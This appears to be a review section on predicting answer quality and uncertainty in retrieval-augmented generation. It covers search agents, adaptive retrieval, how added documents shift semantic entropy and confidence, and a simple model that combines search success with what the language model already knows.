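Training helped a lot. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reranker to add an estimate after its ranking, using 20,000 queries for which a larger model filled in missing relevance labels. One version gave a single number, and the other wrote a 1 or a 0 for each of its top passages. Their average correlations with ranking quality were 0.563 and 0.545, compared with 0.494 when a 32-billion-parameter model judged each passage. The single number was badly calibrated, with an error of 0.394, compared with 0.188 for the list. Both versions add only a few tokens to the output, whereas measuring agreement takes 20 extra rankings.

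### Following an agent that searches repeatedly

Tian and colleagues studied Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, two agents that decide when to search and when to stop, on 3,610 factual questions. They used search predictors to estimate the quality of each search, and tried three search engines: BM25, BM25 with a reranker, and a dense engine.

Switching Search-R1 from BM25 to the better dense engine improved its answers and reduced the number of searches it made. Its F1, which here measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, rose from 0.42 to 0.57, while its average number of searches fell from 2.5 to 2.0.

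Predicted quality usually fell from one search to the next. The agents stopped searching once they had answered a question, so the average for a fifth search covers only the harder questions, which they hadn't answered after four. The drop therefore doesn't show that the agents' queries got worse.

The predictions for the first search correlated only weakly with the quality of the final answer, at 0.01 to 0.25. In five of the six combinations of agent and engine, the number of searches correlated more strongly with answer quality (−0.11 to −0.32) than the best search predictor did. But that number is known only at the end, while a prediction is available after the first search, when the agent can still change its query.

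Even a good search can lead to a bad answer if the documents are out of date. When asked who would take the throne after the queen died, Search-R1 searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia twice and answered "Charles, Prince of Wales", which was counted as correct. Charles became king in 2022, so that answer would now mislead a user, but the same search would still lead to the same prediction about whether the answer is correct.

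An agent could also use its own uncertainty to guide its searches. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) describes a simple version of adaptive retrieval. If the model's stated confidence in its first answer is below a threshold, it answers again with up to five retrieved passages. The system uses this confidence only once, to decide whether to search, and doesn't update it after reading the passages. The paper leaves repeated exchanges between the model and the search system to future work.

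The team tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 3,000 questions. The system's average F1 was 0.483, compared with 0.467 for always retrieving and 0.401 for never retrieving. It used 20% fewer passages than always retrieving but 28% more tokens, because it generated an extra answer. Low confidence predicted which questions retrieval would help, with an AUROC of 0.628.

The gain over always retrieving probably didn't come from better decisions about when to retrieve. On one dataset, GPT-5.5 retrieved for all 500 questions, just as always retrieving does, yet its F1 was 0.015 higher, which is about the size of the average gain. That difference must come from something else, such as the different prompts or random variation between runs. The comparison with random retrieval, which the system beat in 17 of 18 settings, has the same problem because the random results reused answers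 from the simpler systems. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that the systems ran differently.

### Confidence once documents are in the prompt

Researchers designed most uncertainty methods for prompts that contain only a question. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out how uncertainty should change when a system adds documents to the prompt. The last column shows how often semantic entropy changed in the right direction for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Natural Questions.

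| Answer after adding documents | What the documents support | Uncertainty should | Correct change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The answer | Fall | 77% |
| Unchanged | A different answer | Rise | 34% |
| Changed | The new answer | Fall | 92% |
| Changed | The old answer | Rise | 36% |
| Unchanged | Neither, because they are unrelated | Stay the same | Not tested this way |

Semantic entropy usually fell, even when it should have risen. But for these figures, the team counted the documents as contradicting an answer whenever the answer didn't match the reference, without checking the documents. Some may have supported the wrong answer, in which case the model would understandably become more certain. The team reports getting similar results when it had a language model compare the documents with the answers.

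Irrelevant documents also lowered uncertainty on average. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, they reduced semantic entropy from 4.86 to 4.37 for Llama 2 and from 5.66 to 3.73 for a Mistral model. But when Llama 2 kept its answer, its entropy rose from 3.90 to 4.32. The overall fall must therefore come from questions where an irrelevant document changed the answer. The model may have taken a new answer from the document and repeated it in every sample.

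Soudani and colleagues multiplied each uncertainty score by a factor that depends mainly on how well the documents support the final answer. When MiniCheck measures support, the factor for an unchanged answer is 0.2 if it is fully supported and 1.15 if it has no support. This correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions, and by similar amounts on two other datasets. However, it would make a wrong answer look more certain if a document supported that answer.

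Stated confidence has related problems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave models a correct passage, either alone or with two others that a language model had written. Adding irrelevant passages raised the models' average confidence and lowered its AUROC. Adding passages that supported a wrong answer harmed calibration the most. Average confidence stayed about the same, although the models now had good reason to be less sure.

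Liu and colleagues then trained models on about 2,000 examples to judge the passages before answering, which improved calibration. Under one of their rules, a model that finds conflicting passages should answer as though it had none. This protects it from false passages, but the rule is questionable because it also discards the correct passage, which was always present in these tests.

In other experiments, confidence didn't always rise. In *URAG* (2026), adding ten irrelevant documents to ten retrieved ones lowered both accuracy and certainty for most systems on two of three datasets. The drop in certainty is desirable because the answers were less accurate. On the third dataset, where the model already did well without documents, neither changed much.

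Relevant documents have mixed effects too. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tested three newer models on questions that they answered correctly both with and without relevant documents. The documents made the models clearly more confident on TriviaQA and on a set of yes-or-no questions. Only one model became clearly more confident on PopQA, and none did on Natural Questions.

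These differences make it risky to reuse a confidence cut-off chosen without documents. An answer with 80% confidence from memory and one with 80% confidence after reading five passages may have very different chances of being right. The model may also answer when the documents don't contain enough information. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models in this situation often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

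### Combining predictions from both sides

A prediction for the whole pipeline has to account for what the search found and what the model can do with it. Let s be the chance that the documents contain enough to answer the question, a the chance of a right answer if they do, and b the chance if they don't. Then

chance of a right answer = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here is an invented example in which a is 0.85:

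| Model | Search likely to succeed (s = 0.9) | Search likely to fail (s = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely knows the answer (b = 0.3) | 80% | 52% |
| Usually knows the answer (b = 0.8) | 85% | 82% |

A perfect prediction of search quality would be valuable for the first model and nearly useless for the second. This may be one reason search predictions correlated so weakly with the agents' answers.

Search research can help estimate s, but its predictors would need a different target. A list can have a high nDCG even if none of its many relevant passages states the answer. A method like QPP-GenRE could judge whether each passage contains enough to answer the question, instead of whether it is relevant. Usefulness also depends on which model reads the passage, so the 2025 work with the duet example predicts how useful each passage will be to the particular model and uses those predictions to estimate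 uncertainty.

Both a and b have to be estimated on the language model's side. A score taken before retrieval, such as Internal Confidence, could help estimate b. Estimating a is harder, because the model's confidence after reading the documents may reflect how much text it has read as well as how good the text is. Comparing the model's answers with and without the documents, and checking whether the documents support the final answer, would give more information than that confidence alone.

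*Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes how much the retrieved documents improve an answer from how good the final answer is, because a model that can answer correctly without the documents can do well even when they are useless. On Natural Questions, combining several kinds of predictor gave the most accurate predictions of performance. The paper suggests including the readability of the documents, which predictors of search performance usually ignore.

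Testing a combined predictor properly would require a language model's answers to the same questions with and without retrieved documents, reference answers to grade them against, and labels showing which documents contain enough information to answer the question. TREC collections usually have labelled documents but no reference answers, and sets of factual questions, which do have reference answers, come with few labelled documents. A language model could fill in the missing labels, but if the predictor used the same model, their shared mistakes could make the predictions look more accurate than they are.
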